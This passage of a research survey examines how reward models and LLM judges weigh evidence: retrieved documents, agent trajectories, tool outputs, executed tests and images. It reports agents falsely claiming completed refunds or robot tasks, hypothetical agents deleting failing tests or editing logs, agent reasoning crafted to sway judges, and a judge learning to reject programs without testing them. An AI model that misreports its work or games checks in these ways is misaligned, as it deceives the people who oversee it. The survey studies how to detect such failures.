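*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models and prompted judges on 1,485 pairs. The pairs cover general helpfulness and harmlessness, reasoning across several documents, precise citation, declining to answer, and conflicts between documents. The best judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, scored 78.3% and GPT-4o scored 69.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on citations was about 10 points lower than on general helpfulness, which suggests that judges seldom check whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

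The same Skywork judge scored only 39.6% on ContextualJudgeBench. Stricter scoring explains part of the difference, but the labels differ too. The labels in Jin and colleagues' benchmark came from four language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because long documents made human annotation difficult. If those models neglect the documents in some cases, judges that do the same will score higher on that benchmark. On a sample of 300 pairs, the labels' correlation with a human annotator's preferences averaged 0.84, but it was only 0.74 for reasoning across documents.

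The part on conflicts uses the opposite standard from Lee and colleagues' test. GPT-4o wrote false documents to mix into the evidence, and the better response is the one that avoids their false claims. A judge can succeed either by weighing the documents against one another or by ignoring them all and relying on what it already knows. Skywork's 83.2% on this part therefore doesn't show that it reads documents well, and averaging it with the citation score combines two different abilities.

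The benchmark has some practical value for choosing a reward model. Jin and colleagues had two Llama models write 32 responses to each question, and seven reward models picked the best. Reward models that scored higher on multi-document reasoning tended to improve the final answers more, with an average correlation of 0.80. However, the study tested only seven reward models, and it scored responses by how much of the right answer they contained, which favours longer responses.

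Better training pairs appear to help considerably. *RAGferee* (2025) turns existing question-answering datasets into preference pairs that put support from the documents ahead of style. A reward model trained on ordinary preferences can do well by learning what a polished answer looks like, but polish is a poor guide to the label in these pairs, so the model has to compare the response with the documents. With only about 4,000 pairs, the method produced reward models of 7 to 24 billion parameters that beat earlier ones of 70 billion or more by 15.5 points on ContextualJudgeBench. Some of the earlier models were trained on as many as 2.4 million general pairs. The kind of pair evidently mattered more here than the number of pairs or the size of the model.

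### Long inputs

Reward models are often trained on short prompts and then used to score responses to long ones. Prompts in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, average 47 tokens according to Jin and colleagues, while a few retrieved pages can contain thousands.

Xu and colleagues measured how document and response length affected six strong judges, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. When responses were longer than 256 tokens, average accuracy fell from 58% with the shortest documents to 21% with documents of more than about 1,000 tokens. When responses were very short, it rose from 57% to 64%. This pattern makes sense if the judge has to find the passage behind each claim, because the number of possible comparisons grows with both lengths.

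Length is probably only part of the cause. The longest responses in the benchmark are in the part on concise answers, where even o1 scored 15.3%, so the 21% figure partly reflects a preference for longer responses. A cleaner test would pad the documents with irrelevant pages and leave the responses unchanged. The six judges also generate their verdicts as text, and a reward model that computes a single score from its final internal state may lose accuracy at a different rate.

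## Do judges of agents and programs read tool outputs and execution traces?

A judge of an agent typically reads a trajectory containing the agent's reasoning, its actions, its tools' outputs, and a final report to the user. The agent writes much of this itself, and only some of it can be used to check the agent.

| Part of the trajectory | Where it comes from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
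| Reasoning | The agent writes it | What the agent wrote about its plans and beliefs |
| Actions | The agent chooses them and software logs them | What the agent tried |
| Tool outputs | The tools return them | What happened when it tried |
| Final report | The agent writes it | What the agent claims |
| Files and databases afterwards | The environment, as the agent left it | Whether the result exists |

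The logged actions, tool outputs and final state record what happened, whereas the reasoning and final report are the agent's account of it. Even the record is not wholly independent of the agent, because an agent that writes its own tests determines what counts as passing, and one that can edit files may be able to edit the log.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that reads dates. The agent changes the code, runs 42 tests and reports that they all passed, but the log records one failure. The judge should reject the repair. We can test whether the judge relies on the log or the agent's report by changing each one separately and checking whether the verdict changes.

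| Log | Agent's report | Judge that follows the log | Judge that follows the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 passed | "All tests pass" | Accepts | Accepts |
| 41 passed, 1 failed | "All tests pass" | Rejects | Accepts |
| 42 passed | "One test still fails" | Accepts the code | Rejects |
| 41 passed, 1 failed | "One test still fails" | Rejects | Rejects |

A judge that checks the log and a judge that trusts the report disagree only when the report is false. If 90% of reports are true, the judge that accepts every report without reading the log is right 90% of the time, so a benchmark made mostly of honest reports is a poor way to distinguish the two.

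Real logs are harder to read than this one. Agents often run the tests several times, and early failures are normal. The judge has to find the last run after the last edit and check that it covered the same tests as the earlier runs. If the agent deleted the failing test, the last log shows 41 passes and no failures, and the judge can see why only by finding the deletion in the log.

### Planting faults in correct runs

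Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written refund procedure. A script handles each case correctly, then a second program introduces one fault and replays the rest of the run, so the tool outputs are genuine. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the right amount without checking that the customer is eligible.

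Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, served as the judge in two ways. It first saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. This looks like partial success, but its input was identical to its input for the correct run, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

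paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

| Fault | Judge sees request and reply | Judge sees all steps and is told to check each |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Reply contains an invented promise | 0.16 | 0.18 |

When the judge could see the steps, it flagged every fault of the first four kinds and none of 100 correct runs. A fairly small model can therefore read a short record when its instructions tell it to. When the judge saw all the steps but was told to assess only the reply, paired discrimination on the four kinds fell to 0.69. It still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked the eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

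The judge rarely compared the reply with the record. In one run, the reply ended by saying that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the tool outputs showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of four such invented sentences, the judge caught one 8 times out of 8 and the other three once in 42 runs.

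Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 cases as the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order, done nothing further, and replied as if the matter were settled. The same model was both agent and judge, which may have made the judge more lenient.

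KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, specifies a wider set of alterations to agent trajectories, including wrong arguments, missing steps, made-up tool calls and changed tool results. The judge has to prefer the original trajectory. KC reports results only for ordinary text responses, not for agent trajectories. Changing tool results is also a debatable test, since it doesn't make the agent's conduct worse unless the agent's later steps conflict with the new result.

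### Hiding part of the record

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, November 2026) tested seven judges on four benchmarks by hiding parts of a run in ways that real systems do. One change showed several operations as one larger action, another hid the work of a second agent to which the first had delegated a task, and a third replaced the early history with a marker. Of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record, 31% became wrong or disappeared under each of the first two changes, and 20% did under the third. Putting the hidden steps back restored 85.5% of the lost correct verdicts.

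Some of this instability is unrelated to the evidence. In a smaller test with two of the judges, asking again with the steps still hidden recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, while putting back the exact record recovered 74% to 83%.

The way of asking changed what the judges did with an incomplete record. When several operations appeared as one:

- Judges that gave a verdict directly lost 16% of their correct verdicts, nearly all by switching to a wrong one.
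- Judges that first had to list their evidence and say whether it was sufficient lost 35%, of which about 11 points were wrong verdicts and 24 were cases with no verdict.

The second group made fewer wrong decisions, though it looks less reliable if "no verdict" counts as a failure. Declining to rule is often right when the steps are missing. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, showed the most extreme difference. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents exposed to malicious instructions, its balanced accuracy with the full record was 76.5% under both procedures. With steps hidden, it lost 6% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly and 95% when it had to assess its evidence. Either assessing the evidence made the model far too cautious, or many of its direct verdicts never depended on the hidden steps.

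These percentages cover only verdicts that were correct to begin with. On ATBench, the safety benchmark in the study, balanced accuracy with the full record was only 51% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%, so many of the correct verdicts there must have been lucky.

### When the agent reports a success that didn't happen

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a case in which an airline's agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, where the simulated customer could check the result.

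Advani tested whether five judges from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even with the full task specification. Phrases that asserted completion raised the judges' ratings by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the task was complete.

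Confident language can't fully explain the judges' errors. One prompt removed the agent's closing message and another removed everything the agent had written, leaving the customer's requests and the tool outputs. These prompts should have solved the problem if the judges were reading the record well and were misled only by the agent's account, but they didn't. The sample also makes the task look harder than it usually is, because Advani identified false successes partly by searching the closing message for phrases such as "has been processed". Every false success therefore contained the language that misleads judges.

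A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. For the same number of flagged runs, such detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. They take little compute and are useful for deciding which runs a person should inspect. But the classifier learns which wording goes with failure in one setting and doesn't check the agent's claim of success, so it could stop working if the agent's phrasing changes.

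Agents often have the evidence that would refute their own claims. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and claimed success in 82% and 71% of their failed attempts, respectively. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames, which the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

Both an agent's reasoning and its final report can mislead a judge. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues found in *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) that altering only an agent's written reasoning can change the judge's verdict.

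### Reading a patch or running it

For software, the judge can often get decisive evidence by running the code, though this takes more resources than reading it. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), tests need a working copy of the software for each task, while verifiers that only read can respond to style instead of function. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses a verifier that doesn't run code as a reward in reinforcement learning for coding agents.

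*R2E-Gym* (2025) tested what such a verifier relies on. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to read a bug report, an agent's trajectory and the resulting patch (the proposed change to the code), and to estimate the probability that the patch is correct. The verifier then picked one of 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The paper also trained versions on less of the input to measure what each part contributed. The middle row appears to be the version trained without the agent's written thoughts.

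| Verifier's input | Accuracy | Problems solved by the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, and perfect selection would have solved 64.4%. Since the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed, *R2E-Gym* concludes that the verifier relies heavily on other cues, especially the agent's thoughts. The figures only partly support this, because removing the thoughts accounts for 3.0 of the 3.8 points lost in accuracy but only 1.4 of the 5.2 points lost in problems solved. The rest of a trajectory includes the results of the agent's own test runs, which are valid evidence about the patch.

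In one incorrect run that the verifier approved, the agent's remark "Great! The fix works." was among the text with the highest attention weights. Attention weights are weak evidence of influence, but the example shows the risk of giving a verifier the agent's opinion of its own work.

Running generated tests solved 43.7% of problems, about as many as the reading verifier. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the tests separated good patches from bad ones, and a few tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. Using the reading verifier to narrow the candidates and then the tests to rank those that remained raised the result to 51.0%.

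### Judges that collect their own evidence

A judge with tools can open the spreadsheet, query the database or look up the web page itself. In *AJ-Bench* (April 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps on 516 trajectories from web search, data systems and office software. For data systems and office software, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the state it left behind. The table gives F1 scores. A judge that approved everything would score about 67 if half of the trajectories were successful.

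| Judge | Tools | Overall | PowerPoint tasks | Database tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 59.0 | 45.1 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 72.4 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 64.5 | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 77.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 75.1 | 76.1 | 73.2 |

Tools added about 13 points for both judges, with the largest gains on PowerPoint tasks. A stronger model without tools still did better than GPT-5 mini with them. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5 mini, which scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. More rounds of tool use did help in the tasks where Shi and colleagues varied the number of rounds.

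Of two systems from 2026, one reads transcripts and the other runs checks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares transcripts on a 20-point scale. It averages all the scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking the most likely one. If the model gives 60% to a score of 12 and 40% to 13, the result is 12.4. This avoids many ties, which ordinary judges produced in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed that an agent had never checked its faster database query against the original data, but described the flaw in hedged terms. A coarse score can fail to reflect such a flaw, much as some image judges noted an error without lowering the score. However, the finer scale gives the judge no new information about the run.

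*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) instead uses a four-step system to recreate the machine's final state and test it.

1. It breaks the agent's account into claims and ties each claim about an action to the logged tool call.
2. It derives a list of requirements from the task, without using the agent's account.
3. Separate model calls propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result.
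4. An ordinary program combines the results. If the log is the only support for the outcome, the verdict is "unverified".

Both systems chose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice could affect the result on only 36 tasks, because on each of the others all five attempts passed or all five failed.

| System and model | Correct choices, of 36 |
|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
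| LLM-as-a-Verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |

With the same model, running checks gave six more correct choices. However, Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a passing attempt was among those tied for first, which favours a system with only a few possible verdicts. The lead over the DeepSeek version is about two tasks, too few to support a firm conclusion. Checking one attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three minutes. LLM-as-a-Verifier needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds.

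The extra work can find errors that the benchmark misses. One task asked for a fast program to compute a property of matrices, and one solution passed all the official tests. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer did not meet the condition stated in the task. The official tests never covered such a matrix, so no judge could have found this failure in their results.

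Its six failures had three causes. In two tasks, the system approved a failed attempt because it had checked the result against files the agent itself had produced. In another two, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, for example because it needed an unavailable image model. The first cause shows that a judge can inspect the real state of a machine and still rely on the agent's work. If the agent repairs a database wrongly, the mistake will pass a check against the repaired database.

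### Does a judge use the evidence it can fetch?

Many judges that are given a tool call it too rarely. In one procedure that Sheshanarayana and Goli tested, judges could request the hidden steps but still lost 18% to 25% of their correct verdicts, depending on what was hidden. Supplying the steps directly would have restored most of those verdicts. The losses varied greatly by model: with operations merged on AgentDojo, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 3% of its correct verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, lost 56%.

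A separate question is whether fetched evidence improves the verdict. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) had judges assess solutions to competitive-programming problems. A judge could write and run its own tests but couldn't see the official ones. When it rejected a program, it had to supply a counterexample, a valid input on which the program fails. The table compares one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without tools, with tools, and after further training, which produced a judge called ARBITER. The first two rows come from a set in which two thirds of the programs are wrong, and the last from a set in which all are wrong.

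| Result on the harder problems | No tools | Tools | Tools and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 64.6% | 65.3% | 84.5% |
| Wrong programs for which it found a counterexample | 21.7% | 45.9% | 79.4% |
| Wrong programs approved, second set | 12.4% | 32.6% | 16.6% |

Tools alone more than doubled the number of counterexamples but hardly changed verdict accuracy, which stayed slightly below the 66.7% that rejecting every program would achieve. On the second set, the judge with tools approved far more wrong programs than before. It probably wrote some tests, saw the programs pass and concluded they were correct. If so, the judge gave weak evidence too much weight rather than ignoring it. On the easier problems, where a few tests are more likely to expose a fault, tools raised verdict accuracy from 66.4% to 85.6%.

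Training can also teach a judge to stop using its tools. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the judge could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them. In the final reward scheme, a correct rejection earns only 0.05 out of 1 for the verdict and 0.75 for a counterexample that breaks the program. The remaining 0.20 is for a working input generator, a valid input and the right type of failure.

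The rule can't apply equally to approvals, because no finite set of tests proves a program correct. ARBITER can therefore still approve a program without evidence, and it approved about one in six of the wrong programs in the second set. A judge can also find counterexamples without running code. Across all the problems, Claude Opus 4.8 found them for 75.7% of the wrong programs without any tools, while ARBITER found them for 62.7%.

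### Letting fixed rules decide the clear cases

Some records are so clear that no model needs to interpret them. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, October 2026) describes FALCON, a system that looks for security flaws in code. One model writes scripts that attack the program, and software records what happens when they run. A crash counts as a violation. If the program doesn't crash, 21 fixed detectors look for signs of a successful attack, such as a forbidden command or a leaked file. Another rule clears runs with no suspicious activity, and a model judges only the traces that remain unclear.

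The table shows how well each method classified runs from a security benchmark with known answers. Costs are relative to having GPT-5.2 judge the source code.

| Method | Accuracy | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Relative model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5 mini | 98.7% | 2.7% | 2 |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5.2 | 98.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 judges every trace | 88.0% | 23.9% | 52 |
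| GPT-5.2 judges the source code | 61.2% | 50.4% | 100 |

GPT-5.2 was 27 points more accurate when it saw what the program did than when it read the code. It caught 99.8% of the violations in the traces but wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the safe runs. The fixed rules avoided most of these false alarms, so the model did best when it had the fewest cases to decide.

This test used inputs already known to reveal whether a program is safe. In ordinary use, FALCON has to find such inputs itself, and a detector can only flag attacks that were tried. When FALCON has no valid attack to judge, it therefore reports "no evidence" rather than "secure". The attack scripts can also produce a false result, for example by replacing the function they are meant to test or carrying out the forbidden operation themselves. In tests on larger software projects, FALCON's checks rejected 11% of the scripts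 for such reasons.

Fixed rules work best when a violation leaves a recognisable mark. In Mohammadi's support desk, eight rules caught every fault of four kinds without calling a model, but they caught none of the invented promises because no rule checked the reply. The judge that checked each step also missed most of those promises, so such a system would need a separate check of every claim in the reply against the tool outputs.

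## How do reward models learn to score without the evidence?

A reward model trained on preference pairs can learn to score without its evidence, like the code judge that stopped running tests when only its verdicts earned reward. If the wording of two responses is enough to predict which one the annotators preferred, the model can get its training loss close to zero without using the image.

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues measured how often reward models can score responses from the wording alone. They trained models built on InternVL2-8B, each on one of three public datasets of preference pairs about images.

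| Dataset | Training questions | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V compared four responses to each question |
| POVID | 16,336 | A correct answer beats the same answer with errors inserted |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | A person's corrected version beats the model's original response |

They then removed the images from training, from testing, or from both. The next table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

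| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Reward models trained and tested without images were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than those trained and tested with them, even though the tasks were captioning and answering questions about pictures. The gap is small because the datasets' labels are largely predictable from the text. The last row covers the models developers would use, which were trained with images but lost only 2.8 points on average when tested without them.

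### Accuracy on other datasets

Predicting labels from text would be harmless if the same textual patterns held everywhere. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues also tested each reward model, with images, on the other two datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
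| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this. When Li and colleagues trained a model on only 3,000 questions from VLFeedback, it averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on the full set. The model trained on POVID's 16,000 questions averaged 53.9% on the two datasets it wasn't trained on.

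A fall in accuracy between datasets could have other causes. For instance, GPT-4V and human annotators may disagree about what makes a response good. Li and colleagues therefore devised a more specific measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation:

1. Train a text-only twin of the reward model, with the same starting weights and the same pairs but no images.
2. Use the twin to divide the test pairs from another dataset into those it ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly.
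3. Measure the accuracy of the ordinary reward model, with images, on each group, and subtract.

Suppose the text-only twin ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly. If the ordinary model is right on 54 of those 60 (90%) and on 20 of the other 40 (50%), the degradation is 40 points. The actual degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of datasets, with a mean of 39.5. So the ordinary models did far worse on the pairs that the twin got wrong, even though they had the image.

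Part of that difference probably has causes other than shortcuts. Some pairs are hard for any model, some have wrong labels, and two models with the same starting weights and training pairs will share some mistakes even without shortcuts. Even a reward model that used images well would therefore probably show some degradation, though it is hard to see how these causes could account for 40 points.

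### The trace an inserted error leaves

In POVID's pairs, the rejected response is a correct answer with false details added, and those details often have nothing to do with the question. For example, if the question asks for the colour of a bus, the preferred response might be "The bus is red" and the rejected one "The bus is red, and a dog is sitting next to it." A reward model could learn to check the image for the dog, but it could also learn that unrequested details are a sign of the rejected response, which it can detect without the image. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both responses of a POVID pair in one stress test, neither the text-only twin nor the ordinary model gave the correct response the higher score.

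Length is the most familiar shortcut in preference data, but it explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the preferred response is longer | Best accuracy from length alone | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 31.5% | about 68% | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | 59.8% | about 60% | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | 67.8% | about 68% | 85.5% |

Li and colleagues also balanced the test sets so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. The text-only models became only slightly less accurate. Balancing removes length as a cue but leaves every other difference between the responses, such as only one of them mentioning an unrequested dog.

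Length may still contribute to the failures on new data. Preferred responses tend to be shorter in POVID and longer in RLHF-V, so a model that learned to prefer shorter responses from POVID would often choose wrongly on RLHF-V. But the POVID model did not always choose the shorter response. Doing so would score about 32% on RLHF-V and 40% on VLFeedback, and the model scored 47.8% and 60.0%.

The process that generates the rejected responses determines which shortcuts are available. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show this mathematically. Under simplifying assumptions, the score that minimises the loss for a response y to an image and question x is

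s(x, y) = (1/β) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + constant

Here p is the probability of y among preferred responses, q is its probability among rejected ones, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The formula rewards anything more common among the preferred responses than the rejected ones, whether that is accuracy, length or a turn of phrase.

They tested this by training a single scoring layer on top of a fixed vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The preferred responses were always captions written by people, but the rejected ones came from different sources.

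- When the rejected captions were a model's captions of the same images, the reward model scored 36% on a general benchmark, below chance. It also preferred captions with more invented content. It had apparently learned to recognise who wrote the caption.
- When they were captions of other images, it reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. Telling a caption about horses from one about a kitchen requires only a rough idea of the picture's topic.
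- When they were the original captions with a small factual change, such as a blue fence in place of a red one, the training carried over to the benchmark. With equal numbers of pairs, it raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points more than a curated preference dataset did.

Changing one fact keeps the author and style the same, and usually the length. Unlike POVID's method, it replaces a detail instead of adding one. The change can still be detectable without the picture, as when a caption describes a blue banana.

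### Giving more weight to pairs the text cannot settle

Li and colleagues, who worked with the three existing datasets, doubt that cleaning them is practical because people may not notice the patterns that a model exploits. They instead keep the pairs as they are and change how much weight each one gets.

They train the reward model and its text-only twin side by side. For a given pair, let L be the Bradley-Terry loss of the main model, which sees the image, and Lt the loss of the twin. The pair's weight is

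w = Lt / (L + Lt)

and the main model trains on w × L. The table works through three pairs.

| Main model's loss, L | Twin's loss, Lt | Weight, w | Weighted loss, w × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In each of the first two rows, the main model gives the human choice a probability of 67%. The twin gives it 30% in the first row and 90% in the second. The first pair, which can't be decided from the text, therefore counts almost four times as much as the second, which can.

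The weighted loss can never exceed the twin's loss. To see why, rearrange the product:

w × L = Lt × L / (L + Lt)

The fraction L / (L + Lt) is at most 1, so w × L is at most Lt. Li and colleagues treat w as a constant when they compute updates, so the gradient of a pair's weighted loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has size w × (1 − e^(−L)). This is also at most Lt, because 1 − e^(−L) is never larger than L.

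The third row shows a drawback of the limit. The main model gives the human choice a probability of less than 1%, yet the pair has almost no effect on training because the twin already predicts that choice. The method can also amplify label errors, because the twin will often fail to predict a wrong label and the pair will then receive a high weight.

Li and colleagues also relate the weight to how informative the image is. If both models were as good as their inputs allow, the weight would be 1/(2 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the uncertainty remaining after the text is known that the image removes. This ranges from 1/2, when the image adds nothing, to 1, when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. A weight below 1/2, as in the second row, means the twin currently fits the pair better than the main model does.

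With this method, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of the model also improved, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion. The method adds no information to the training data, so these gains are the best evidence that reliance on text caused much of the original failure. Giving extra weight to difficult pairs in general, without reference to a text-only twin, might also help somewhat, so it would be a useful control.

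Showing the model more visual detail helped less. Li and colleagues varied how many pieces the system could divide an image into. More pieces generally improved accuracy on new data for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but raising the limit from 6 to 12 barely changed the degradation.

Developers have to run the twin, a second model of the same size, during training. They can discard it afterward, so the finished reward model is no slower than an ordinary one.

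### Choosing among 64 responses

Li and colleagues next used the reward models for best-of-n selection. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 responses to each question, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the chosen response. The questions came from three benchmarks. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, including reading text in images, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests whether responses invent things. Higher scores are better on all three.

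| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Using the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V to pick the highest-scoring of 64 responses lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4, the result without selection, to 39.9. The ordinary models also lowered LLaVA-Bench scores by 3.7 points with POVID and 0.2 with RLHF-V. Selecting with the reweighted models raised scores in all nine comparisons, and each reweighted model did better than its ordinary counterpart.

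Held-out accuracy did not reveal the failure on MM-Vet. The ordinary models trained on VLFeedback and RLHF-V had nearly the same accuracy on their own test pairs (87.1% and 87.0%), but their choices scored 49.0 and 39.9 on MM-Vet.

Some of the differences between ordinary and reweighted models are small, such as 0.6 points on MM-Vet with POVID. GPT-4o, the grader here, also tends to favour fuller responses, so some of the larger gains on LLaVA-Bench could reflect a change in style.

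### Reward models that can do without the question

Reward models can neglect the question much as they neglect evidence, though the question is part of the task rather than evidence. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to math problems. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were based on Llama-3.1-8B.

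They first measured how far the smaller Skywork model's scores moved when they altered the question but kept the solution. With 32 solutions to each problem, deleting the question changed the scores least, substituting a question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones generally changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Deleting parts of the solution also had a larger effect than deleting the question, and the scores moved furthest when only the final answer remained.

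Xu and colleagues also found that, of all the alterations they tested on rankings, deleting the question changed the order least. They then had each reward model choose a solution. The table gives the average share of correct choices across four mathematical benchmarks. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the Llama models chose from 8 by the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B.

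| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scores the outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the Skywork models kept most of their small gain over no selection, and the Llama models kept 70% to 80% of a much larger gain. With the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. Xu and colleagues tested random numbers only for their effect on scores, so their effect on the rankings is unknown.

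Deleting the question matters much less than altering its numbers because a solution usually repeats what it needs from the question. For example, a solution might begin, "There are 12 boxes with 8 pencils each, so there are 12 × 8 = 96 pencils." If the question is missing, the reward model can recover the problem from this sentence and check the multiplication, but if the question now mentions 15 boxes, the sentence contradicts it. A reward model that compares the question with the solution whenever it has both would produce this pattern.

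Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent instead of whether it follows from the question. The evidence from altered numbers doesn't justify such a harsh conclusion. A solution for 12 boxes is wrong if the question says 15, so a perfect verifier would also change its score sharply. A perfect verifier would also do no better than chance when given the wrong question, because every solution would then be wrong. The Llama models came close to chance, but Skywork 1.5B kept about half of its gain, which suggests that part of its ranking doesn't depend on the question.

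The more serious risk is a solution that misreads the problem and then correctly solves the misread version. If a solver writes "12 boxes with 6 pencils each" and correctly gets 72, a reward model can detect the error only by checking the question. If such solutions are rare, deleting the question lowers accuracy only slightly, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a reward model would catch one. The larger drops in accuracy for the Llama models might mean that the weak solver misread problems more often. A direct test would pair a correct solution with an equally well-written solution to a slightly different problem.

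### Splitting a reward into two parts

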